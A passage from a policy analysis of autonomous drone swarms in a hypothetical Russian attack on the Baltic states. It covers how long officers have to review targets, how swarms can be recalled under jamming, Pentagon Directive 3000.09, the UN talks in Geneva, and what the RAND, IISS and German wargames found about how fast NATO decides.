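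These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since "human decision" can mean approving one attack or setting the rules for thousands. The allies have not agreed on which it means, and their national permissions still differ. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not mean a person must approve every attack. The differences between allies may be growing. ICDS argues that the second Trump administration has dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy in favour of speed, while European governments still give more weight to safety and accountability. Until the allies agree, Lowin's promise is a statement of NATO's intentions that gives little indication of what an Estonian or American drone will be allowed to do.

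Brigadier General Steven Carpenter, who commands the US Army's long-range fires in Europe, expects to have to strike 1,500 targets a day in a war with Russia, or one every 58 seconds, day and night. He told a conference in Wiesbaden that the whole convention centre could not hold enough analysts for that. The next table shows how many people or teams would be needed to approve every target if each could spend eight hours a day on nothing else.

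| Time spent on each target | Total review time per day | Officers or teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25 hours | about 3 |
| 10 minutes | 250 hours | about 31 |
| 40 minutes | 1,000 hours | 125 |

NATO is large enough that it could find 31 officers, and perhaps even 125 teams, so 1,500 targets do not by themselves force it to abandon careful review. But Carpenter was talking about the shortage of analysts who find targets. AI relieves that shortage and shifts the backlog to the people who approve targets. An army that buys the software without adding approvers will end up with one-minute reviews, even if it did not intend to.

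Targets also arrive in bunches. The planners of that early-2026 artillery exercise expected between 600 and 1,200 drones and missiles a day on top of the 1,500 strikes. If 120 of them came within ten minutes, a single officer would have five seconds for each, too little to judge them one by one. She could instead authorise the guns to fire at anything in a certain corridor for the next quarter of an hour. That would still be a real decision, but about a category of targets. This is probably acceptable for incoming drones, but much harder to defend for vehicles near a border, where some may contain refugees or lost conscripts.

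Some evidence from Gaza suggests that people may review automated targets very quickly. Kirichenko notes that Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked up to 37,000 people there as possible militants. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who said he had given each target about 20 seconds. The check was mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account.

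If 2 per cent of Carpenter's 1,500 daily targets are mistakes, officers have 30 to catch each day. They would let three through if they caught nine in ten, and 15 if they caught half. How many they catch depends heavily on whether they can see anything beyond what the software shows them. A view from another camera would help, but getting one takes time.

One compromise is to spend more time on the most dangerous targets. If the 50 most dangerous got forty minutes each and the other 1,450 got one minute each, about seven teams could handle them all. Somebody would first have to pick out the 50. If software did the sorting, a radar that also warned Russia of nuclear missiles might get only one minute.

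## Whether autonomous swarms can be recalled

An officer who takes one minute to approve a strike on a radar may realise five minutes later that the radar also warns Russia of nuclear missiles. Artillery shells would already have landed, but she could still call off drones that are searching for the target, provided that they receive the order and respond to it. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that a swarm could keep attacking after its commanders try to stop it.

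### Weapons that nobody could ever call back

Armies have long used weapons they cannot recall. An artillery shell stays in the air for a minute or two, and a ballistic missile with a nuclear warhead may fly for half an hour. American test missiles can be destroyed by command in flight, but the nuclear missiles in service cannot, partly for fear that an enemy might learn to send the command. Bombers gave leaders more control. During the Cold War, American crews on alert flew towards the Soviet Union with orders to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded message to go on, so they would return if the radio failed.

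Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A gunner, by contrast, knows roughly where a shell will land, and that it will land before much can change. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot normally fires it at a radar he already knows about. The Israeli Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometres.

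A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip one kilometre wide will search 300 square kilometres in three hours, about the area of Malta. In that time the invading column might turn back, refugees might take to the same road, or the governments might agree on a ceasefire. Commanders are therefore more likely to need to recall the weapon during a long search, although they also have more time to do so.

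### How orders reach a swarm

Engineers can direct a swarm in several ways, and the choice affects how easily anyone can stop it.

Under **central control**, one computer plans every drone's path and sends each drone its instructions. Most drone light shows work roughly like this, with the paths loaded before take-off. Stopping the swarm is simple as long as the computer can reach every drone, but an enemy who destroys the computer or jams its transmitter cuts them all off at once.

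In a swarm with leader drones, the operator communicates with a few drones that pass instructions to the others. This requires fewer long-distance links, but if a leader misses an abort order, its whole group may continue.

With **local rules**, each drone responds to its neighbours. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds would flock convincingly if each one avoided collisions, matched its neighbours' speed and direction, and stayed near them. Nobody has to plan the flock's path. Military swarms can add rules for dividing up an area or choosing different targets. An abort order can spread from drone to drone over short radio links, which are harder to jam than long ones, but only if the designers include a rule for passing it on. They must also prevent a false order from spreading the same way.

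Real systems often combine these methods. For example, an operator might assign an area to each leader while local rules keep the drones from colliding.

### Four ways to stop one

| Method | Needs a radio link? | What the enemy can do | Main cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort order | Yes | Jam the order | Each drone needs a reliable receiver |
| Time limit | No | Hide until the time runs out | More drones to cover the same period |
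| Area limit | No, but the drone must know where it is | Send false satellite navigation signals | Drones give up targets that cross the boundary |
| Disarming on lost contact | Yes, to keep fighting | Jam the link and switch off the attack | Drones are useless under heavy jamming |

Time limits are the most dependable of these, because no radio signal can affect a simple clock inside the drone, but short limits can be expensive. To keep 50 drones over an Estonian forest for three hours, NATO would need 50 drones with a three-hour limit or 300 with a thirty-minute limit, unless the drones could land, recharge and take off again. Rosenberg, the EFDI planner, told Manea that NATO can replace drones and sensors far more easily than soldiers. That is a good reason to accept limits that waste some drones, though a weaker one if factories cannot replace them fast enough.

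Area limits matter most close to the Russian border. A drone that compares camera images with a stored map can stay within a boundary without satellite navigation, but over snow-covered forest its position estimate may be wrong. If false satellite signals shift a drone's position estimate by ten kilometres, the boundary it actually follows shifts by the same distance.

Operators could send drones a regular signal, and any drone that received none for, say, ten minutes would disarm. A Hague convention of 1907 set a similar rule for drifting sea mines, which states could lay only if the mines became harmless within an hour of the minelayers losing control of them.

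### Jamming and the order to stop

Autonomous swarms are hard to recall mainly because an enemy can jam drones that depend on a communications link, while drones that work without one may miss the order to stop. Improvements such as terminal guidance make drones more useful in battle but make it less attractive to have them disarm when they lose contact.

An abort order may still get through jamming that cuts a pilot's video, because it can be sent much more slowly. Live video may take a million bits a second. An abort order fits in fewer than a thousand bits, including a digital signature that proves who sent it, so at 100 bits a second it takes less than ten seconds to send. Other things being equal, a jammer needs about 10,000 times as much power to drown out this slow signal as to drown out the video. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so in open terrain a jammer that cuts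 the video from ten kilometres away would have to come within about 100 metres to block the abort order.

In practice the margin would be smaller, because the transmitter might be far away and the jammer close. Hills block slow signals as well as fast ones, and makers of the cheapest drones may leave out a separate receiver to save money.

The signature solves most of the problem that worried the missile designers. Each drone stores a public key, which can check an order but cannot create one, so an enemy who captures a drone does not learn how to switch off the others. The message also needs a date or serial number, so that an enemy cannot record a real abort order and broadcast it again the next day.

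### An abort order to 500 drones

In a hypothetical example, 500 armed NATO drones are searching for Russian vehicles when the two sides agree on a ceasefire. Headquarters sends an abort order that has a 90% chance of reaching each drone. On average, 450 drones stop and 50 continue.

Suppose headquarters sends the order three times, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A drone misses all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. In a swarm of 500, an average of 0.5 drones would then continue, with about a 39 per cent chance that at least one does. A fourth attempt would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent.

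But radio failures usually have a cause, such as a jammer or a valley, that is still there a minute later. The next table shows the average number of drones that continue if some are blocked on every attempt.

| Attempts | All failures independent | 25 drones always blocked, the others fail at random | The same 50 drones always blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | about 26 | 50 |
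| 3 | 0.5 | about 25 | 50 |

After sending a recall order once, headquarters cannot tell whether a silent drone has stopped, because jamming may have blocked only its reply. Headquarters can resend the order and count the drones that acknowledge it, but the same uncertainty remains for any that stay silent.

If jamming blocks the same 50 drones throughout, repeating the recall order does nothing, and only a limit set before launch will stop them. Suppose each drone finds something to attack about once every two hours of searching. With three hours of battery left, about 39 of the 50 will attack. If a timer disarms them after 20 minutes, about eight will. Eight attacks after a ceasefire could still be enough to end the ceasefire.

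The risk also depends on whether headquarters sends the recall order to every drone or only to group leaders. If the 500 drones fly in 20 groups of 25 and only the leaders receive the order, three independent attempts still leave an average of 0.5 drones unrecalled. The chance that any drone continues falls from 39 per cent to about 2 per cent, but each failure now involves a whole group. Russian commanders might accept that a single drone had strayed, but they would find it much harder to believe that a coordinated attack by 25 was an accident.

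NATO could also reverse the default, as the bomber crews did, and have the drones attack only if they receive new permission every 20 minutes. The same imperfect radio would then make 50 drones stop when NATO wanted them to fight. A government worried about escalation should generally prefer this error, but a brigade commander whose troops are under attack might not.

Safety devices can also fail more often in war than in tests. The makers of the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism, claimed that only about 1 per cent failed to explode. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Norwegian People's Aid and other investigators concluded from unexploded bomblets on the ground that the real rate was about 10 per cent. If the drones' timers failed as often, about five of the 50 jammed drones would still be armed after their time limit.

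### What trials and combat have shown

Swarms used in combat have been small, such as the three-drone groups that Ukrainian units have flown. Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, used 117 drones, but Kyiv said each had its own pilot, so it was not a swarm. Ukraine's security service also said some drones that lost their signal had switched to AI and continued along a planned route.

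The larger numbers come from trials and announcements. In January 2025 the Swedish armed forces and the defence company Saab presented software meant to let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once. A year later Chinese state television showed an experiment in which one soldier supervised more than 200. These demonstrations show that one person can launch and direct many drones. They are much weaker evidence that the same person could stop the drones under jamming, which would require a different test.

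The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats failed during a US Navy test off California in May 2025. They rejected their commands and idled, as their fail-safe required, and became a hazard to other vessels. For escalation control, stopping is the right way to fail, but an enemy could easily disable a fleet that stops whenever its software has an error.

Individual aircraft have escaped control. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost contact with an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan. An American fighter shot at it as it approached the border, and the drone's operators regained contact in time to crash it into a mountain. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link in Maryland and flew about 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington. A software fault had prevented it from returning to base automatically. The operators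 recovered it using another control station.

Neither aircraft was choosing targets, but a drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 probably was. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cites a New York Times investigation which found that Russian operators directed the drone to the station and its software then selected a target, believed to be propane tanks. This was a single drone, however, and there is no indication that anyone tried to recall it.

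No swarm is publicly known to have kept attacking after its operators tried to stop it, so the fear of an unstoppable swarm is a prediction based on how the technology works. The lack of cases is only modestly reassuring, because few armies have used swarms in combat, most small drones run out of battery within an hour, and armies have little reason to publicise a failed recall. The Reaper and Fire Scout incidents suggest that individual failures are likely once NATO and Russia are flying thousands of machines, but that a second control link or a nearby fighter jet can often prevent a failure from becoming a disaster.

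### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has a detailed policy on these problems, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Its 2023 text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has several rules that bear on recall:

- A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.
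- Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- The Pentagon must design AI in weapons so that people can disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

Scharre (2023) pointed out that the area limit was new, because the 2012 version had limited only time. He also noted that the testing rules had become looser, since they now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as intended, whereas before they had to "ensure" it.

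The directive sets no maximum time or area. A commander who intended a twelve-hour search over half of Estonia could authorise it and still comply. It is also unclear whether every autonomous weapon must accept an abort order after launch. The Department of Defense defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage, but its wider definition of autonomous weapons includes some without such supervision.

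The 2012 version of the Department of Defense text also had an explicit rule for jamming. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that lost contact could not start selecting targets that no authorised person had chosen. The policy section of the 2023 text has no such sentence. It may have seemed redundant, because the text now exempts semi-autonomous weapons from special review only if they have no autonomous mode. A drone that began choosing its own targets after losing its link would have such a mode, so senior officials would normally have to approve it before development and again before use.

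Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against incoming objects are exempt from this review. Most automated guns for shooting down Russian drones would probably qualify for the exemption, but drones sent to hunt armoured vehicles would not. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and a Russian invasion would surely count as one. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and conduct its reviews transparently. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or the forces of other countries. The last omission matters in the Baltic states, where most of the units running the uncrewed zone would be European.

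The 2023 text may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the new version was due around 3 September. None appears to have been made public by early December.

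Other documents suggest a looser policy. The Pentagon revised American targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revised doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice.

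Written rules also need people to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Some projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve. But an army that does not monitor its software is unlikely to discover that an update has broken the abort function.

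### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

States agree more about recall than the public arguments suggest. In 2023 the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the United States and Russia, agreed that states should limit the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons' operations where necessary to comply with the law. States mainly disagree about whether such limits should be legally binding and who should decide what they require.

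Treaty supporters want new binding law. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position and wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Before the Review Conference of November 2026, seven countries, including NATO member Belgium, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Although Ukraine depends on drones more than almost any other country, it also supported a protocol or was willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026).

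The United States opposes a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons and has preferred national policies and voluntary commitments. One such commitment, a 2023 political declaration, lists deactivating a misbehaving system as an example of a suitable safeguard. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that some American defence leaders think the country may have to build these weapons if its competitors do.

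Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is enough. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it accepted that a person or a higher-level control system should be able to intervene and shut a weapon down, but it wanted each state to choose its own methods of control. This would allow Russia to count a timer, an abort order or another computer as sufficient control. At the Review Conference, Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

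The conference ended early on 21 November after overnight negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. About 100 states had wanted binding rules soon, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

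The new mandate will not restrain either side in a war before 2028, although Nakamitsu is right that the parties have moved from discussion to drafting. In 2028, Russia could block a binding protocol or decline to join it. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty might bind some of NATO's European members but not Russia or the United States, and allies would then have to operate one border network under different laws.

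The convention has produced precise limits before. Its 1996 rules on mines require at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must deactivate those that fail to do so, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Both Russia and the United States accepted these rules. A protocol on drones could similarly specify, for example, how many may remain armed an hour after their authority to attack expires.

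### Checking another country's software

Testing a few drones would show little about a whole fleet. Suppose Russia let inspectors choose 20 drones at random and send each an abort order, and all 20 stopped. The true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean 70 drones in a swarm of 500 failing to stop. To show that the rate was below 1 per cent, the inspectors would need about 300 successful tests in a row, under jamming like that in a real war.

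Inspectors could use a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a program, to check whether Russia had changed the software after they left, if they could trust the device that calculated it. The fingerprint would only identify the program, so to find out what it does, they would have to study the code and the trained model. Neither NATO nor Russia is likely to allow that, because the inspectors would also learn how to deceive the drone.

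Even full access might not be enough. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained AI system is computing, cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. A simple abort circuit that cuts power to the detonator is easier to check than a trained model, and so is the size of a battery. A battery that lasts 30 minutes limits a drone to 30 minutes of flight, whatever its software does. But both armies want drones with longer range, so they have little reason to accept small batteries.

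Fujimoto and Benz also describe confidence-building measures, in which states share information without agreeing to limits. NATO could announce that its drones disarm after 30 minutes or when they leave a published area. Russia could not verify this beforehand, but NATO would still benefit from the limit because its drones would be less likely to break a ceasefire. Russian commanders might come to believe the announcement during a war if they saw drones break off their attacks at the boundary. They would have to distinguish these drones from ones that had crashed, missed their targets or gone off course.

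## How much time leaders would have in a Baltic war

The main question is whether Russia could seize territory worth keeping before the allies agreed on a response. A drone that disarms after 30 minutes would do so long before the North Atlantic Council could meet. In September 2025, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and the Council took up the matter four days later. That incident overstates how far decisions would lag behind events in an invasion, because an army moves far more slowly than a fighter jet and governments act faster when people are dying.

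### RAND's sixty hours

The best-known estimate comes from wargames that RAND, an American research organisation, ran between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2015. *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* (Shlapak and Johnson, 2016) reports the results. Military and civilian experts played both sides. In the games, Russia attacked with about 27 battalions after a week's warning, which gave NATO time to fly in light infantry and aircraft. Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours.

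NATO had no tanks in the field, and most of its infantry could not retreat. Its aircraft destroyed many Russian vehicles, but Shlapak and Johnson call airpower "rate limited" because aircraft can hit only so many targets a day. NATO's ground forces did not slow the Russians enough to give the aircraft more time. Further games suggested that about seven brigades, including three heavy armoured ones, could prevent the quick defeat for roughly $2.7 billion a year.

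RAND's force lists contain no drones, but its finding about rates can be applied to them. In the earlier invented case, NATO must destroy 480 vehicles and one drone in ten succeeds. NATO would have to launch about 130 drones an hour to finish within 36 hours, but fewer than 30 an hour if ditches and minefields made the advance last a week.

The games also left out most of the politics by assuming that the allies would use their week of warning to send troops. The 60 hours are therefore an estimate of how fast Russia could win against an alliance that had already agreed to fight.

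### The German game on Lithuania

On 1 December 2025 the newspaper *Die Welt* and the German Wargaming Center at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg ran a game about those political decisions. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they called it *Ernstfall*, German for a real emergency. Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026) describes the design. Nine of the 16 players formed the German government and three the Kremlin. The other four played NATO's secretary general, the president of the European Commission, the American secretary of state and the Polish prime minister. Both sides moved at the same time, in rounds that each covered a fixed period, and referees used a rulebook to work out the results.

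The wargame's scenario began in October 2026, with Russia claiming that Lithuania was starving Kaliningrad and demanding a humanitarian corridor. Alexander Gabuev, the scholar who played Putin, told Meduza that his team used drones to bring the area under fire and mined the Polish-Lithuanian border before sending troops. ERR News' *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'* puts the force at some 15,000 soldiers, while LRT (2026), Lithuania's public broadcaster, says 12,000. Columns from Belarus and Kaliningrad met at the Lithuanian city of Marijampolė in less than a day. Russian drones had also mined the roads out of the German brigade's base.

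Drüten (2026) recounts in *Russia Attacks a NATO Country in a War Game* that the German players activated civil emergency plans, turned back Russian oil tankers, declared a constitutional state of tension and introduced conscription. Their last decision was to place a European force of up to 5,000 soldiers around the corridor. The American secretary of state refused to discuss Article 5. Joseph Verbovszky, one of the game's leaders, said afterwards that only military action would have made Russia adjust, and that the German side had failed to take it.

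Lack of time is a poor explanation for this result. The German team met at every stage but spent its meetings on other things. The law also allowed the government to send troops to fight in an emergency and ask parliament for approval afterwards. Franz-Stefan Gady, who played Russia's military chief, had counted on German hesitation. The Independent's *Wargame simulating Russian attack on Nato suggests Kremlin could ‘achieve goals’* quotes him as saying "this was enough to win".

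Drones helped only the attacker in this game. NATO had no uncrewed zone and the Lithuanian army played almost no part, which angered Baltic critics. Drüten replied that the game was meant to test German choices, according to Euromaidan Press' *Enter the "gray zone"* (2026). Gabuev conceded that real governments would probably have had intelligence reports and reacted sooner. The game is good evidence that a government can waste several days, but not of how far Russian troops would get.

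### Estonia in 2029

A newer game included the local defenders and ended quite differently. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, ran it over one day in September 2026, simulating the first 72 hours of a Russian attack in 2029, a year after a ceasefire in Ukraine. UNIAN's *Russia Could Seize Part of NATO Territory During an Attack*, citing The Guardian, reports that NATO generals commanded about 25,000 troops, while experts with combat experience in Ukraine directed 40,000 Russian troops.

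In an IISS wargame paid for by Estonia, Russian forces crossed the Narva river, but the first division across lost about 80 per cent of its combat effectiveness within a day. After three days Russia held 135 square kilometres, or 0.3 per cent of Estonia, but not Narva or Tallinn. Some allied units were down to a third of their strength. *Estonia would halt Russian attack with heavy losses, IISS wargame finds* (Ruitenberg, 2026) stresses that the attack stalled, while *Estonia quietly paid 86,500 euros for a British war game* (Meduza, 2026), reporting the same result, stresses that NATO would struggle to defend Estonia.

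In an IISS wargame, Russia flew about 5,000 drone sorties a day, ten times as many as NATO could manage in the same sector. Drones caused most of NATO's losses, according to takoekino.pro's *IISS провел варгейм*, which appears to repost an Israeli news story. The game measured drone use by the number of flights, so it tested the effect of drone numbers more than the effect of autonomy.

NATO's delay in this game was military, because its reserves began to move only when commanders knew where the main attack was. By then Russia had its foothold. The British 4th Light Brigade was waiting in southern Estonia, where Russia threatened to cross the border but never did. Russian forces detected the brigade as it drove north in the dark. Its effectiveness fell to about 60 per cent on the way and 40 per cent by the end of the third day, according to the IISS report quoted in London Loves Business'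 *War game delivers stark warning*. NV's *Что будет, если Россия нападет на Эстонию*, a Ukrainian column, points out that the officers in the south could not have known that the attack there would not come. The brigade was in Estonia when the game began, so London had already decided to send it. The German players never reached that sort of decision.

The most favourable result for automated defence comes from a war game with 12,000 AI-guided HX-2 attack drones. In UNITED24 Media's *War games show how 12,000 AI drones could shatter Russia's Baltic invasion*, Greg Melcher, the former US Navy Department official who oversaw the game, said that most frontline states could defeat up to three Russian armies within a week or two, giving Article 5 forces time to arrive. But to use 12,000 drones in two weeks, the defenders would have to launch about 860 a day, and in the IISS game NATO managed only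 roughly 500 flights of all kinds a day. The drone game was also built around one company's product, so its result deserves extra caution.

### How quickly the allies have agreed before

NATO's own history gives a better idea of political speed than the games do.

| Event | Time the allies took | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the United States, September 2001 | One day, then three weeks to confirm | Article 5 |
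| Turkey's Article 4 request before the Iraq war, February 2003 | Six days | Planning for Turkey's defence, in a committee where France had no seat |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | The same day | Activation of defence plans |
| Russian drones over Poland, September 2025 | The same day | Consultation only |
| Russian fighters over Estonia, September 2025 | Four days | A statement |

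The Council moved fastest when the attack was obvious or when governments had expected it for months. In 2003 France, Germany and Belgium objected to planning for Turkey's defence, and the other allies got around France by moving the decision to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. The Council took four days to meet after Russian jets entered Estonian airspace in 2025, but this is weak evidence of how fast it would act in wartime, because the jets had left and nobody was in danger.

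On the night of the Polish incident, Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several drones hours before the Council met. Two days later Grynkewich began moving more aircraft and air defences to the east. Commanders can therefore do a good deal before the Council agrees on anything, at least over allied territory.

The need for unanimity makes delay likely even if nearly every government is quick. If each of NATO's 32 members independently had a 95 per cent chance of deciding within 12 hours, the chance that all of them would do so is about 19 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it is only about 72 per cent. In reality the decisions are not independent, because governments watch one another, and Washington above all. The United States could persuade most of them within an afternoon by taking a clear position, or hold up a decision indefinitely by refusing to agree.

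Even after allies agreed to act, NATO would still have to move troops. Bringing in reinforcements would take days at best and weeks at worst, according to Antena 3's *„Am fost șeful armatei ruse. Am atacat NATO și am câștigat*, which summarises an article by Gady.

### A timeline of an incursion

Harvard's Belfer Center examines two main dangers on NATO's north-eastern flank, a large offensive to close the Suwałki Gap and a small seizure of land that grows out of sabotage and similar pressure. The hypothetical timeline below describes a small seizure near Narva in 2029. It assumes that EFDI's uncrewed zone works by then, and its military figures come from the war games.

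**The last two weeks: ambiguous warning.** Russia holds an exercise across the river, and drones keep crossing the border.

- *Machines* can count vehicles and compare the total with earlier exercises. They cannot detect an order that Putin has not yet given. Stray drones are a weak sign too, since some are Ukrainian ones knocked off course, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung points out.
- *Commanders* can do more than governments may realise. Estonia can call up reservists and empty Narva, whose residents had left before the attack in the IISS game. SACEUR can raise readiness, shift surveillance flights and ask capitals for troops.
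- *The Council* must decide whether to activate the regional defence plans. Drüten reports that this would give SACEUR broader authority to request and move forces. It takes a consensus of the allies, though not Article 5.

**The first border clash: seconds to minutes.** At three in the morning Russian drones attack Estonian sensors, and assault boats enter the water.

- *Machines* can shoot down the drones automatically. Munitions already circling can attack the boats, if somebody has given them permission.
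- *Commanders* on the spot may fire in self-defence, and so may the British soldiers serving beside them. SACEUR can direct the fighters on air policing duty, which he commands in peacetime as well. He would need political approval to strike inside Russia.
- *The Council* decides nothing, because most of its members are asleep.

**The first hour.** At the IISS game's rates, Russia flies about 200 drone sorties in this hour and NATO about 20.

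- *Machines* have by now destroyed vehicles and killed people on both sides. They have also produced most of the information that reaches ministers, including any mistakes.
- *Commanders* in Estonia are fighting under national orders, and the president can declare a state of war without waiting for parliament. SACEUR can alert units, but most of those he wants still belong to governments that have not released them.
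- *The Council* can start to gather. Its ambassadors live in Brussels and could meet before breakfast, but they need instructions from home.

In the IISS game, the defenders wrecked one of the two crossings within the first day, and on the second day they inflicted heavy losses on the attackers at the other. In the German game, the Russian columns joined up within the first day.

- *Machines* can keep attacking at the crossings for as long as supplies last, and can look for signs of a second attack elsewhere.
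- *Commanders* have to choose where to send reserves. If SACEUR waits for certainty, he may repeat the British brigade's late and costly drive north.
- *The Council* has to decide whether Article 5 applies. Governments that own long-range missiles must also decide whether to allow strikes on Russian soil, and Grynkewich's plan calls for those strikes early. They would be giving the most dangerous permission of the war when they knew least about it.

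Within the first three days, Russia holds the edge of a capital, a fortified corridor, or a small and battered bridgehead, depending on the war game.

- *Machines* are running short on both sides. Russian drones may still be keeping reinforcements out of the Baltic Sea and the Suwałki Gap, as they did in the IISS game according to Adevărul's *Cum ar eșua, în 72 de ore, o invazie rusă într-o țară*.
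- *Commanders* can hold the line and prepare a counterattack. SACEUR can say what it would take.
- *The Council* must choose between retaking the land and bargaining over it. With one or two more turns, the IISS players might have seen Narva surrounded, so waiting is a choice as well.

### Authority delegated in advance

Frontline states don't want the first two stages to depend on a meeting in Brussels. They can avoid this by deciding in peacetime what commanders or machines may do when certain conditions arise. Lithuania's parliament has already authorised the country's forces to engage drones that fly illegally in restricted airspace, according to Euromaidan Press. ERR News reports that, after the German game, the Lithuanian armed forces said neither Article 5 nor other countries' decisions would affect when they started to act.

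Short distances explain much of the time pressure on leaders. Vilnius is about 30 kilometres from Belarus. In RAND's games, the attackers covered the 200 kilometres to Tallinn at an average of three to six kilometres an hour. At that pace, they would reach Vilnius in five to nine hours. On an undefended road, the trip could take one hour. With its capital so close to the border, Lithuania's government has very little ground to give up in exchange for time. Ruben Stewart, who directed the IISS game, told The Guardian that being unable to make that trade is a clear military shortcoming.

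The other reason is deterrence. In Foreign Policy's *I Was the Russian Commander in a War Game* (2026), Gady writes that deterrence also depends on what the enemy believes about the defender's resolve. His team gambled that Berlin would hesitate. It could not have made the same gamble against weapons that Lithuania had already permitted to fire at any armoured column crossing its border. Russia might still expect to destroy or jam the weapons, but it would have to plan for a fight.

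Advance authority leaves the allies legally free to decide whether to send troops, fire their own missiles or invoke Article 5. But in practice, ministers who learn that a Russian battalion has already been hit on Estonian soil can no longer consider letting the incident pass. A frontline state could also strike well beyond its own border. In the IISS game, Estonia bombed oil depots in St Petersburg within three days, and Russia might retaliate for such an attack against other allies as well as Estonia.

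For this reason, the IISS urges allies to agree beforehand on responses, escalation thresholds and targets behind the front, according to takoekino.pro. UA.News' *A military simulation modeled a Russian Federation offensive against Estonia in 2029* reports that the European Union is working on something similar for attacks too small for Article 5. Such agreements save time only if they are specific. If allies agree only to "respond to a serious violation", they will still have to decide during the attack what counts as serious and how to respond.

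### If the allies disagree once machines are firing

A deadlocked Council could not order Estonia to stop defending itself. Estonian drones would keep firing, and the disagreement would be over what other countries contribute to them.

In the German game, the American secretary of state was willing to keep NATO's command structure running and supply intelligence, but not to send American troops east or strike Russian targets with American aircraft. Under EFDI, that intelligence may be what directs weapons to their targets. If an American satellite finds a Russian column and an Estonian rocket destroys it, Moscow may not accept that Washington has stayed out of the fighting. Washington could cut off the data to show that it is staying out, but the Estonian weapons would then have less information and be more likely to hit the wrong vehicle.

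If the allies' permission to use shared weapons lasts until the Council withdraws it, one government can keep it in force by blocking the withdrawal. If the permission lapses after 24 hours unless the Council renews it, one government can end it by blocking the renewal. A reasonable compromise might let each country's own weapons fire within its own territory without a deadline, while permission to use allied weapons or to fire across the border expired quickly. Moscow would then know that it needed to win over only one ally to end that permission. In the German game, the Russian team had begun pressuring Hungary and Slovakia by the third day.

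### When automation costs leaders time, and when it buys time

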